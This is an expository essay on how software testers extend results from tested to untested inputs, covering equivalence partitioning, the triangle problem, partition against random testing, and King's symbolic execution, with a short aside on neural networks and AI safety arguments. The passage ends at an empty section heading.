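# Extending test results to untested inputs: input classes and execution paths in programs, and why neural networks resist the same argument

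## From one tested input to a class of inputs

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the outputs are right. Almost every program has too many inputs for a tester to run them all, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the whole program has to reason from the inputs they ran to the inputs they did not. The standard way to do this is to sort the inputs into classes that the program treats alike and run at least one member of each class. Computer scientists worked out much of the reasoning behind this method for ordinary programs from about 1970 onwards. More recently, researchers have tried to apply the same reasoning to neural networks, the kind of program that underlies current AI systems.

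### Why testers have to sample

A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, because each integer has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007), a textbook treatment of how to choose tests, uses this as its example of a simple function. According to an article in ACM Queue, trying all 64-bit values at one test per nanosecond would take 584 years. Few real tests run that fast, and even at that speed a thousand processors would need about seven months to test this one function.

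The limit matters in practice. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of functions such as sine and logarithm in thirteen software libraries. For functions with a single 32-bit input, they checked every value, so the largest error they report is the largest there is. For functions with two such inputs, such as x to the power y, they could not check every pair, so they used a program to search for inputs that produce large errors. The figures they give for these functions are the largest errors known so far, and an untested pair may produce a larger one. They list one pair of inputs, the second of them 5263617841566842879, for which a function in the widely used GNU C library returns "not a number" instead of infinity. A tester choosing inputs by hand would probably not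 have thought to try that number.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, had made the same calculation for hardware. A computer at his university contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra pointed out that the circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. A tester who treats the circuit as a sealed box can only try a sample, which may miss whole groups of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take account of the mechanism's internal structure.

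Running more tests barely increases the share of possible inputs tested. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* describes an automatic overnight run that tries a few million random inputs. For the function that takes two integers, five million tests would cover about one in every 3.7 trillion possible pairs.

### The inference

What testers do instead rests on an inference with two premises:

> The program passed a test on input a.
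> Input b belongs to the same class as a.
> Therefore the program will pass on input b.

ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, part of a syllabus for certifying software testers, contains a version of this argument. The tester divides the data into classes whose members the program is expected to process in the same way, so a defect that shows up for one member should show up for any other. If so, a single pass rules out failure anywhere in the class, because one failing member would mean that every member fails. *Input Space Partitioning*, a textbook chapter on the method, makes the same assumption when it treats any test in a class as being as good as any other.

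### Programs, paths and partitions

A program is a list of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. The program below returns the smaller of two numbers. It is shortened from an example in *Input Partitioning*, a chapter of course notes on software testing.

```
1   minimum = x
2   if x > y then minimum = y
3   return minimum
```

The input domain is the set of all inputs that a program can receive, here all 2^64 pairs of 32-bit integers. A specification states the correct output for each input. For this program, it might be "return the smaller number, or the common value if the two are equal". The program passes a test if it gives the output that the specification requires, so a test can't be passed or failed without a specification.

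An execution path is the sequence of statements that the program executes on a given input. On the pair (7, 3), line 1 sets the minimum to 7, the comparison in line 2 is true, the program changes the minimum to 3, and line 3 returns 3. On the pair (3, 7), the comparison is false, so the program skips the assignment and line 3 returns the 3 that line 1 stored. These are the only two paths, since every pair with x > y follows the first and every pair with x ≤ y follows the second. A path condition is a formula that is true of exactly the inputs that follow a given path, such as x > y for the first path.

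The two paths divide the input domain into two classes of about 9.2 × 10^18 pairs each. Such a division is a partition if the classes do not overlap and together cover the whole domain. It is easy to choose overlapping classes by mistake. In an example from *Input Space Partitioning*, a tester sorts files into those in ascending, descending and arbitrary order, but an empty file or a file with one entry belongs to all three classes. The chapter recommends asking two separate yes-or-no questions, whether the file is in ascending order and whether it is in descending order. For an empty or one-entry file, the answer to both is yes.

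The argument also assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same path and the same output. The little minimum program is deterministic. Many programs seem nondeterministic because their testers left something out of the input. A procedure that inserts an item into a collection may behave differently depending on whether the item is already there, so the state of the collection is part of the input too. The processor can also matter. Gladman and colleagues note that the same compiled program may return different results on Intel and AMD chips, because the two makers implement certain instructions differently. A tester has to count these factors as inputs or hold them fixed. Otherwise a pass on input a does not guarantee a pass on a second run of a, let alone on b.

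### Classes from the specification and classes from the code

A tester can derive the classes from the specification or from the code. Equivalence partitioning, as *Input Partitioning* defines it, starts from the specification. If a program should accept whole numbers from 1 to 99, the tester forms three classes, for acceptable numbers, numbers below 1 and numbers above 99, and tries a representative of each. The tester can do this before any code is written. Once there is code, the tester can instead read it and put inputs that follow the same path in the same class. The course notes call the classes from the specification the expected ones and the classes from the code the actual ones.

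For the minimum program the two divisions can coincide. Both the specification and line 2 separate the pairs in which x is larger from the rest. Suppose the programmer had instead written the comparison as "if x − y > 0", which looks equivalent. The largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and on many machines a result beyond that wraps round to a negative number. With x = 2,000,000,000 and y = −2,000,000,000, such a machine computes the difference as −294,967,296, skips the assignment and returns x, the larger number. This pair is in the same class as (7, 3) under the specification, since x is larger in both, but in a different class under the code.

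A tester who works only from the code can also miss faults. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* describes a converter that should accept plain text, HTML and PDF files, written by a programmer who forgot about PDF. A tester who works from the specification will try a PDF file and find the omission at once, but one who reads only the code can exercise every line without trying a PDF, because no line handles that format. Both testers want homogeneous classes, in which the program is either right for every member or wrong for every member, but neither the specification nor the code automatically provides them.

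### Four conditions

For the step from a to b to be sound, and worth taking, four things have to be true of the classes.

1. Someone can check whether an input belongs to the class. One comparison settles that (7, 3) belongs to the class x > y.
2. The whole class shares one known computation. On every pair with x > y, the minimum program carries out the same statements and returns y.
3. That computation is right across the class. Whenever x > y, the smaller number is y, so returning y meets the specification for every such pair.
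4. The classes are few and large enough to be useful. Two classes cover all 2^64 pairs of the minimum program, so one test can stand for about nine quintillion inputs.

Because membership must be checkable, the tester cannot use the class "all the inputs that the program gets right." The class is homogeneous, since every input in it passes. But the tester can find out whether b belongs to it only by establishing that the program is right on b, which is what the tester wanted to infer.

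A program can apply the same computation to every input in a class and still be wrong for some of them. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* gives the example of a program meant to solve ax² + bx + c = 0. When b² − 4ac equals zero, the program takes a branch that reports exactly one solution, −b/2a. For x² − 4x + 4 = 0 this gives 2, which is correct. The inputs a = 0, b = 0, c = 5 follow the same path because they also make b² − 4ac zero, but the formula then divides zero by zero, and the equation 5 = 0 has no solution. Random testing would be very unlikely to expose this fault, since it would have to pick zero for both a and b.

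So we need a reason why the computation is right for the untested members of the class. ezyang (2011), in a blog post on what it means for a test to generalize, suggests that a class of equivalent inputs corresponds to one case in a larger mathematical proof, and that each case can be argued separately. The proof for the minimum program, for example, has two cases, x > y and x ≤ y, and each takes one line.

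Without the requirement that classes be few and large, a tester could satisfy the other three requirements by putting every input in its own class. Membership would be obvious, each class would trivially share one computation, and one test per class would show whether that computation was right. But for a program that takes two 32-bit integers, this would require 2^64 tests. Grouping inputs by execution path can lead to the same problem, because the number of paths in real code can grow quickly. Two IF statements in a row can produce four paths, and sixty-four can produce 2^64. If each number of loop repetitions counts as a separate path, some programs have infinitely many, as *Input Partitioning* points out. As a workaround, the notes recommend trying a loop with zero, one, two and some larger number of repetitions and treating these as representative. That is a second inference from tested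 cases to untested ones, and it needs its own justification.

### Neural networks

A neural network also turns an input into an output, but nobody writes its rules line by line. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns any other total into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero outputs 2 when it receives 3 and 4. When it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it outputs 0. The weights come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to make the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

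Dijkstra's point that there are too many inputs to test applies even more strongly to language models. A language model receives text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different inputs only ten tokens long, and people routinely enter far longer ones. Developers' tests before release will therefore cover a tiny share of the inputs the system receives afterwards. If someone could show that a new input belongs to the same class as a tested one, in a sense that satisfies the four conditions, the earlier result would be evidence about that particular input, whereas a success rate on a sample gives only an average. Some proposals for AI safety arguments have this form, but they replace the execution path with a mechanism, the part of a network's internal computation that supposedly produces a given behavior.

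## The triangle problem and the limits of equivalence partitioning

A standard exercise in equivalence partitioning is to test a program that reads three whole numbers, the lengths of three sides, and reports whether they form an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or no triangle. The program takes only a few lines, but experts disagree widely about how to test it. *Teaching Domain Testing*, Kaner's report on ten years of courses for software testers, cites recommendations of 4, 6, 65 and 140 tests.

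### Nine classes for three sides

Three positive numbers a, b and c are the sides of a triangle if each is smaller than the sum of the other two. For example, (3, 4, 5) qualifies, but (3, 4, 9) doesn't because 9 is greater than 3 + 4. A triangle is equilateral if all three sides are equal, isosceles if exactly two are, and scalene if all three differ.

The program has four possible outputs, but a tester would usually divide the inputs into more than four classes. The equal sides of an isosceles triangle can be a and b, b and c, or a and c, and each pair gets its own class because a programmer who writes out the three comparisons can mistype any of them. Any of the three sides can also be too long to form a triangle, which gives three more classes. With one class each for equilateral triangles, scalene triangles, and inputs with a zero or negative side, the total is nine.

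Next the tester picks representatives. If the classes are homogeneous, any member will do, but testers favor boundary values, the members next to the point where the correct output changes. For a field that accepts numbers from 0 to 99, Kaner gives −1, 0, 99 and 100 as the usual choice. Programmers often get a comparison wrong by one, and only a boundary value exposes that. Suppose the programmer rejects a triangle when c is greater than a + b but forgets the case where they are equal. The program correctly rejects (3, 4, 9), but it accepts (2, 3, 5), whose sides lie flat on a line.

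| Class | Typical member | Boundary values |
|---|---|---|
| Equilateral | (5, 5, 5) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Isosceles, a = b | (5, 5, 3) | (2, 2, 3) |
| Isosceles, b = c | (3, 5, 5) | (3, 2, 2) |
| Isosceles, a = c | (5, 3, 5) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Scalene | (4, 5, 6) | (4, 2, 3), (2, 4, 3), (2, 3, 4) |
| Not a triangle, a too long | (9, 3, 4) | (5, 2, 3) |
| Not a triangle, b too long | (3, 9, 4) | (2, 5, 3) |
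| Not a triangle, c too long | (3, 4, 9) | (2, 3, 5) |
| Not a triangle, a side zero or negative | (−4, 5, 6) | (0, 5, 6), (5, 0, 6), (5, 6, 0) |

That makes 22 tests. The zeros need three separate tests because a program may check the sides in turn and stop at the first bad one. Kaner points out that a test combining several bad values would then exercise only one of the checks.

The preference for boundary values is hard to reconcile with the theory that all members of a class are equivalent. Kaner calls boundary values better representatives than other members because they are more likely to reveal an error. But if one member can reveal an error that another misses, the class is not homogeneous, and a pass on a typical member does not justify a conclusion about the rest. Some classes have no boundary, such as a set of 100 printer models advertised as compatible with the same printing standard.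 For a company that has to choose among them, Kaner advises picking the model most prone to the trouble in question, such as one with poor memory management for a test that needs a lot of memory.

### A faulty program that passes every test

The following program gives the right answer on all 22 inputs in the table.

```
1   if a <= 0 or b <= 0 or c <= 0 then return "not a triangle"
2   if a = b and b = c then return "equilateral"
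3   if a = b or b = c or a = c then return "isosceles"
4   if a >= b + c or b >= a + c or c >= a + b then return "not a triangle"
5   return "scalene"
```

The program's lines are in the wrong order. On (1, 1, 5), it finds two equal sides in line 3 and returns "isosceles" before it reaches the check in line 4. The tests for sides that are too long all happen to use three different numbers, so none exposes the mistake. If the sides range from 1 to 100, the program is wrong on 7,500 of the 1,000,000 possible inputs.

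A tester who learns of this can split the classes again, separating non-triangles with two equal sides from the others, and add (1, 1, 5) and its two rearrangements. The programmer then moves line 4 above line 2, and the new program passes all 25 tests. On a machine where 32-bit sums wrap round to negative numbers, the program still rejects a valid triangle with sides of 1.5 billion, 1.4 billion and 1.3 billion, because b + c comes out as −1,594,967,296, which is less than a. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, observe that a tester can always blame the definition of the class for such a miss, since some finer division would have separated the successes from the failures. The tester can't know which division that is until the failure turns up.

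Many of the extra tests that experts recommend concern faults unrelated to arithmetic. Computers store the digits 0 to 9 as the codes 48 to 57, so "/" and ":", with codes 47 and 58, are boundary values for a program that has to reject anything but digits. A user may enter two sides instead of three, or wait an hour between entries and trigger a timeout. Typing 2, 2 and 3 with an hour's delay tests the same arithmetic as typing them promptly with a space before the first number, but could reveal different faults. Kaner therefore defines two tests as equivalent relative to a potential error if both could reveal that error or neither could. Under this definition, each error the tester has thought of has its own partition of the inputs, so no single partition is correct for all of them.

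Testers can learn to agree on input classes. Kaner describes a course by Sowmya Padmanabhan in which 23 students, after 15 hours of instruction, produced remarkably consistent analyses of a page-setup window. But their agreement is not evidence about the program, because all 23 could have overlooked the same fault.

### When passing tests would prove correctness

Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) was an early attempt to state what a set of tests needs if passing it is to prove a program correct. They looked at test criteria, meaning rules that determine which sets of tests are thorough enough. "At least one test from each of the nine classes" is a criterion, and a great many different test sets satisfy it. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their two requirements in logical notation. In words, they are:

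- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict. Either the program passes every one of them or it fails every one.
- A criterion is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, it fails at least one test set that satisfies the criterion.

The theorem is that if a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes a single test set satisfying the criterion is correct. To see why, suppose the program passed but is wrong on some input. By validity, it fails some test set that satisfies the criterion. By reliability, it then fails every such set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

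For the faulty triangle program, the nine-class criterion is valid but not reliable. The program fails if the tester chooses (1, 1, 5) to represent the class in which c is too long, but passes if the tester chooses (3, 4, 9) and (2, 3, 5). The criterion "run exactly the 22 tests in the table" is reliable, because only one test set satisfies it, but not valid, because that set misses the fault.

In their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May credit Weyuker and Ostrand with noticing that every criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no permitted test set exposes. The program therefore passes all of them, which makes the criterion reliable. For a correct program every criterion has both properties, even one that requires only the test (3, 4, 5). So whether a criterion has both depends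 on which faults the program contains, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that their theorem is useful only if someone can show that a test is reliable, and they gave examples in which running every statement or every path is not enough. Zhu and colleagues report that Howden soon showed that no computable criterion meets both requirements in general.

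Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, applied the requirement to individual classes instead. Their "revealing subdomain" is in effect a homogeneous class. The non-triangles with two equal sides form such a class for the faulty program, which returns "isosceles" for all of them. Any member exposes the fault, so a tester who suspected that programmers might check for equal sides too early could form this class and need only one test for each pair of equal sides. Such a class works for the fault it was designed around, but the tester has to think separately of the class containing the large triangle whose sums wrap round.

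### The uniformity hypothesis

Each class rests on the assumption that if the program is right on one member, it is right on every member. Bougé calls this a uniformity hypothesis and makes it explicit because a finite number of passed tests cannot by themselves support a conclusion about infinitely many inputs. The hypothesis is about the program and the specification, and the tester's choice of test from the class does not affect whether it is true.

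In *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, Bernot builds an account of testing around such assumptions. A testing context consists of hypotheses about the program, a set of tests, and an oracle, which decides whether each test passed. The tester wants a context in which the program is correct if and only if the hypotheses hold and every test passes. Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. At one extreme, the tester assumes nothing about how the program treats different inputs and tries them all. At the other, the tester assumes that the program is correct and runs no tests. Every practical test set falls between the two.

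Bernot's example is a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. Under one rule in the specification, if the new number n is larger than the first number m on the list, the output should be m followed by the result of inserting n into the rest. To test this rule, a tester has to choose n, m and the rest of the list. Bernot first limits the list's length with the regularity hypothesis that if the rule holds for all lists up to some size, it holds for all lists. With up to two further numbers p and q on the list, there are four numbers to choose, and they can stand in 4! = 24 relative orders, such as m < p < n < q. Bernot treats each order as a class and adopts the uniformity hypothesis that if the rule holds for one choice of numbers in that order, it holds for all of them.

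Bernot concedes that both hypotheses are strong and may seem unreasonable, but says they describe what testers already do. Writing them down at least lets critics examine them. For instance, four numbers that include a tie also have to go into one of the 24 classes. If each test used four different numbers, a program that silently drops duplicates could pass a test in every class and still violate the specification when someone inserts a number already on the list.

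The oracle can also contain a hidden assumption. Bernot gives the example of a faulty stack. A program adds items to the top of a stack (a push) and removes them from the top (a pop). In the faulty version, asking for the top item directly after a pop and then a single push returns the stack's height instead. A tester might judge whether two stacks are equal by comparing their heights and then checking each top item while popping. This comparison never includes a push, so it cannot trigger the fault. Two stacks can therefore pass as equal and still give different results after the next push.

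Proofs of correctness also depend on hypotheses. Bernot remarks that more than half of the factorial programs that people have "proved" correct accept negative numbers and then run forever. Their proofs assumed that the input would not be negative.

### Hamlet and Taylor's theorem

Is there any way of forming classes that guarantees homogeneity? Hamlet and Taylor answer with a theorem. Sort the inputs by the output that the program returns, then sort them again by the output that the specification requires, and intersect the two divisions. Two inputs share a class only if the program gives the same output for both and the specification requires the same output for both. For the faulty triangle program, with sides from 1 to 100, the classes contain these numbers of inputs:

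| Program returns | Equilateral required | Isosceles required | Scalene required | Not a triangle required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isosceles | 0 | 22,200 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Scalene | 0 | 0 | 477,750 | 0 |
| Not a triangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 492,450 |

The program is right for every input in a class on the diagonal and wrong for every input in a class off it, so one test from each non-empty class is conclusive. If all the tests pass, every class off the diagonal must be empty, because a test from any of them would have failed, so the program is correct. This program needs five tests, and the one from the class of 7,500 inputs would expose the fault.

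Hamlet and Taylor call the partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". The tester doesn't have the table. To choose a test from each class, the tester needs to know which classes off the diagonal have members, but the program is correct exactly when none of them do. Proving that they are all empty would therefore prove the program correct and make testing unnecessary. Without that proof, the tester may keep picking inputs that land on the diagonal, which doesn't show whether the other classes are empty.

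These classes meet most of the requirements for a sound inference. They are few and large, all members of a class get the same output, and that output is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. But the tester has no way to check membership without running the test, and so can't tell beforehand whether (1, 1, 5) belongs with the 22,200 isosceles triangles or with the 7,500 failures.

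Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partitions are flawed whether or not their classes mix successes and failures. If a large class does mix them, the tester still has to search it for the failures, however carefully it was defined. If the tester knows that the inputs in each class either all succeed or all fail, the work of proving the program correct is already done.

### Partition testing against random testing

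To find out whether imperfect classes are still better than none, researchers compared partition testing with random testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the whole domain and ignores the classes.

Suppose a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs in use. A random test passes with probability 1 − θ, so n independent tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If the tester instead draws nᵢ tests at random from each class i, with failure rate θᵢ, that probability is 1 minus the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all classes.

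For the faulty triangle program with sides from 1 to 100, the failure rate θ is 0.75 percent. Because all sides are positive, only eight of the nine classes apply. One random test from each of the eight finds the fault with probability 4.4 percent, while eight random tests from the whole domain find it with probability 5.8 percent. Partition testing does worse because five of its eight tests are genuine triangles, which the program always classifies correctly, compared with about four of eight random tests. But if the tester also separates non-triangles with two equal sides from the other non-triangles, one test per class is certain to find the fault.

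Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared partition testing with random testing on simulated programs. In the case that Hamlet and Taylor examine most closely, the input domain had 25 classes of varying size, and one partition test in each class was compared with 25 random tests. Each class had a 2 percent chance of a failure rate above 98 percent, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9 percent. The classes were therefore close to homogeneous, which should have favored partition testing. When Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulation, partition testing found at least one failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. Duran and Ntafos calculated that 32 random tests would do as well on average as the 25 partition tests, so partition testing is worthwhile only if each of its tests takes less than 1.28 times as much effort as a random one. *On the Efficiency of Automated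 Testing* examines how much effort the analysis can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

Hamlet and Taylor then varied the simulation. Changing the share of classes with high failure rates from 1 to 30 percent made little difference to the comparison. Making the classes more homogeneous helped partition testing only modestly. The widest gap in this series came when every class failed on either more than 99 percent or less than 1 percent of its inputs. The probabilities were then 0.49 for partition testing and 0.34 for random testing. Hamlet and Taylor list random testing as 85 percent as effective here, though 0.34 is only 69 percent of 0.49. They may have averaged the ratios of individual trials. By either figure, partition testing's advantage is larger than their summary suggests.

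Concentrating tests where failures are likely did help. In one variation, Hamlet and Taylor made classes with high failure rates less likely to receive a random test, and the gap between partition and random testing widened to 0.71 against 0.48. In another, they made the failing classes much less homogeneous, with failure rates as low as 20 percent, and partition testing lost at most 22 percent of its effectiveness. They concluded that a few classes with failure rates far above the average are more useful than many nearly homogeneous classes with ordinary failure rates. Duran and Ntafos had thought homogeneity was the important factor.

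### Confidence and fault finding

These results explain the title of Hamlet and Taylor's paper. Peculiar inputs are useful for finding faults, but estimating how often a program will fail in use takes a great many inputs that resemble that use. To be 99 percent confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs, a tester has to draw about 4.6 million inputs at random from normal use and see no failure. If passing one test in each of 100 classes is worth about as much as passing 100 random tests, it supports only about 98 percent confidence that the program fails less than once in 25 runs. Hamlet and Taylor hold that no clever choice of classes can make up for a difference of this size.

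Hamlet and Taylor also consider a stricter goal: confidence that the program has no defects left, whether or not anyone would ever run into them. For this goal, dividing the domain can increase the number of tests needed. Suppose that a tester wants the probability of a hidden failure to be at most 0.001 over 20 classes. Each class then has to meet a limit of about 0.00005, because the risks add up across classes. At 90 percent confidence, Hamlet and Taylor's formulas require about 46,000 tests per class, or 920,000 in total, compared with 48,300 random tests over the whole domain. (They print a ratio of 38 where these formulas give 19, but the conclusion is the same.) Partition testing needs fewer tests only if the tester accepts very low confidence. Hamlet and Taylor regard this defect-rate model as more questionable than the other one. It treats tests as independent draws from all the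 ways the program can run, but a tester who can only choose inputs has no obvious way to make such draws.

They still see uses for partitions. Classes drawn from the specification are good at finding cases the programmer forgot, which they describe as the most common kind of mistake. A class in which nearly every input fails helps a programmer locate the fault. Some catastrophic failures are so rare that random tests would almost never produce them, so a tester has to construct a class that targets them. They also propose "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be wrong, such as routines by the least experienced programmer, routines that have failed before, and late changes to the design.

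But once the programmer has fixed the faults that such tests exposed, there is no reason to think that the tests still provide any special information about the program. This is always true of a final test before release, because the company releases the program when its tests stop finding failures.

### Replies in defense of partitions

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied when partition testing is better or worse than random testing. According to *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 1995), they found that partition testing is better if all the classes are the same size and the tester takes the same number of tests from each. Chen and Yu (1994) extended this result to classes of different sizes, showing that partition testing does at least as well as random testing whenever the number of tests in each class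 is proportional to its size.

To prove this, let pᵢ be the share of inputs in class i, and take n·pᵢ of the n tests from that class. The probability that all the partition tests miss the fault is the geometric mean of the pass rates 1 − θᵢ, weighted by pᵢ and raised to the power n. For random testing, it is the arithmetic mean with the same weights, raised to the same power. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so partition testing with this allocation is never more likely than random testing to miss the fault. According to *Proportional Sampling Strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), proportional allocation is, under certain conditions, the only form of partition testing that outperforms random testing wherever the failures lie.

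The guaranteed advantage can be tiny. Triangles and non-triangles each make up almost exactly half of the million inputs with sides from 1 to 100. Four tests from each half have a 5.87 percent chance of finding the fault in the triangle program, compared with 5.84 percent for eight random tests. Proportional allocation also assigns very few tests to small classes. Equilateral triangles are one input in 10,000, so a tester who followed the rule strictly would need 10,000 tests to include one.

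Gutjahr (1999) questioned the assumption that failure rates are fixed, known quantities. The tester is uncertain about them before testing, and this uncertainty favors partition testing. Suppose that one class contains 99 percent of all inputs, 24 others share the rest, and each class is homogeneous, with an independent 1 percent chance of failing on every input. Nearly all of 25 random tests will then fall in the large class, where every test after the first is redundant, so the chance of finding a failure is little more than 1 percent. One test in each class finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 percent. A tester who believes that the classes are homogeneous is therefore right to spread tests among them. However, the calculation assumes that a small class is as likely to be faulty as a large one, and it counts a failure that users almost never meet the same as one that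 they meet every day.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) likewise defends partition testing and reports that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. These replies weaken the claim that partitions hardly help to find faults, but they do much less to restore confidence in a program that passes its tests. By Chen and Yu's inequality, 100 proportionally allocated tests that all pass are at least as strong evidence as 100 random tests that all pass. The inequality guarantees no more than that, and 100 passing random tests support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

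### Equivalence classes in aviation software

Equivalence partitioning is also part of DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Cantone (2020) examines the standard's requirements in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a report for the US Navy's weapons test center at China Lake. Testers must exercise whole-number and real-number inputs using valid equivalence classes and boundary values, and must also try invalid values to check whether the software handles them. The standard defines an equivalence class as one in which testing a representative value is equivalent to testing any other value. This requires the classes to be homogeneous, but the definition does not explain how to find such classes.

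Cantone looks for a relation between inputs that would produce such classes. To divide the domain without overlaps, the relation must have three properties: every input is related to itself; if a is related to b, then b is related to a; and if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c. "Differs by at most 2" lacks the third property, since 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7. A tester therefore can't form classes just by grouping numbers that are close together. Cantone proposes "drives the program along the same code path", which has all three properties, and concludes that it yields exactly the classes the standard describes.

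The triangle program is a counterexample. Both (5, 5, 3) and (1, 1, 5) follow the same path, passing lines 1 and 2 and returning "isosceles" in line 3 because a equals b. The program is right about (5, 5, 3) but wrong about (1, 1, 5), which isn't a triangle. The program for quadratic equations had the same problem. To rule out such faults, someone has to compare what the path does with the specification. Here, that comparison reveals the fault without running any tests, because line 3 returns "isosceles" for any positive sides of which exactly two are equal, while the specification also requires each side to be smaller than the sum of the other two.

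## King's symbolic execution, from two small procedures to the Unix utilities

To compare a path with the specification, someone has to work out what the program returns for every input that follows the path. This is easy for the triangle program, because each of its paths returns a fixed word, but harder for paths that do arithmetic. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) describes how a computer can do this work. The computer runs the program on symbols that stand for arbitrary numbers, so the outputs are formulas over those symbols. King placed this method, symbolic execution, between ordinary testing, which leaves every untried input in doubt, and proofs of correctness, which were not yet practical for routine use. *Symbolic Execution* (Gurfinkel, 2019) traces the method to a 1975 conference where King and another group (Boyer, Elspas and Levitt) each presented a version.

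### SUM: one run for all inputs

King's first example adds three integers in a roundabout way.

```
1   X = A + B
2   Y = B + C
3   Z = X + Y - B
4   return Z
```

The table compares an ordinary run on 1, 3 and 5 with a symbolic run on a, b and c.

| After line | Ordinary run | Symbolic run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X = 4 | X = a + b |
| 2 | Y = 8 | Y = b + c |
| 3 | Z = 9 | Z = (a + b) + (b + c) − b = a + b + c |

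The ordinary run shows only that SUM returns 9 for these three numbers. A faulty procedure that returned B × B would have passed the same test. The symbolic run shows that SUM returns a + b + c for any three integers. One run is enough because SUM has no branches, so every input follows the same path.

### POWER: a path for each number of repetitions

The second example raises X to the power Y by repeated multiplication.

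```
1   Z = 1
2   J = 1
3   if Y >= J then
4       Z = Z * X
5       J = J + 1
6       go to line 3
7   return Z
```

Let x and y be the symbolic inputs. Different values of y now lead to different paths, so the computer has to record which inputs each part of the run applies to. It does this with the path condition, which starts as "true" because every input reaches line 1.

At an IF statement, the computer substitutes the current formulas into the test and tries to prove that the path condition implies the test or that it implies the test's negation. If one of these holds, all the remaining inputs go the same way and the path condition stays the same. If neither holds, some inputs go each way, so the run forks into two copies, one adding the test to its path condition and the other adding the negation.

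POWER forks every time it reaches line 3:

1. J is 1, so the test is y ≥ 1. The path condition "true" doesn't settle it. The copy that fails the test gets the path condition y < 1 and returns 1. The other copy sets Z to x and J to 2.
2. The test is now y ≥ 2 and the path condition is y ≥ 1. That doesn't settle the test either, since y could be 1 or 5. The copy that fails gets the path condition "y ≥ 1 and y < 2", which for an integer means y = 1, and returns x. The other copy sets Z to x² and J to 3.
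3. The test is y ≥ 3 and the path condition is y ≥ 2. The copy that fails has y = 2 and returns x². The other copy continues with Z = x³ and J = 4.

King draws these forks as an execution tree, in which each finished path is a leaf.

```
is y >= 1?
|-- no:   y < 1    returns 1
|-- yes:  is y >= 2?
          |-- no:   y = 1    returns x
          |-- yes:  is y >= 3?
                    |-- no:   y = 2    returns x^2
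                    |-- yes:  (continues without end)
```

Not every test causes a fork. Another of King's procedures has two loops in a row, each repeating N times. Execution forks at every repetition of the first loop, as it does in POWER. But a copy that leaves the first loop after three repetitions has N = 3 in its path condition, which settles every test in the second loop. The procedure therefore has one path for each value of N, rather than one for every pair of repetition counts.

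### Why the result holds for the whole path

King's argument rests on three properties of the tree.

**Every finished path has a real input.** The path condition starts as "true", which every input satisfies. The computer adds a test or its negation only at a fork, and a fork occurs only if some of the remaining inputs go each way, so at least one input always satisfies the path condition.

**No input satisfies the path conditions of two different finished paths.** Any two such paths split at some fork, where one gained a condition and the other gained its negation. Since every input goes one way or the other at each fork, the paths also cover all inputs on which the program finishes. Gurfinkel describes a program as a collection of partial functions, one for each path, whose domains form a partition of the input domain.

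**We get the same result whether we substitute numbers for symbols before or after running a program.** King calls this commutativity. If we run POWER on 5 and 2, it returns 25. If we run it on the symbols x and y and then substitute 5 and 2, only the leaf with path condition y = 2 applies, and its formula x² also gives 25.

Commutativity holds because each symbolic step does to the formulas what the ordinary step does to the numbers. At the start, substituting 5 and 2 into the formulas gives the values that the variables have in the ordinary run. An assignment applies the same operations to the formulas and the values, so they still agree afterwards. A test also comes out the same for both, so the ordinary run follows the copy whose path condition is true of 5 and 2. Since every step preserves the agreement, the formulas and values also agree at the end.

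The inference for POWER is therefore:

> For every input with y = 2, POWER returns x².
> The input (5, 2) has y = 2.
> Therefore POWER returns 25 on (5, 2).

This is a deduction. The symbolic run establishes the first line for every input that follows the path, so there is no need for a uniformity hypothesis, which assumes that untested inputs behave like a tested one. We also know which computation the inputs in the class share, and we can check whether an input belongs to the class by substituting its values into the path condition.

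### What the formula leaves open

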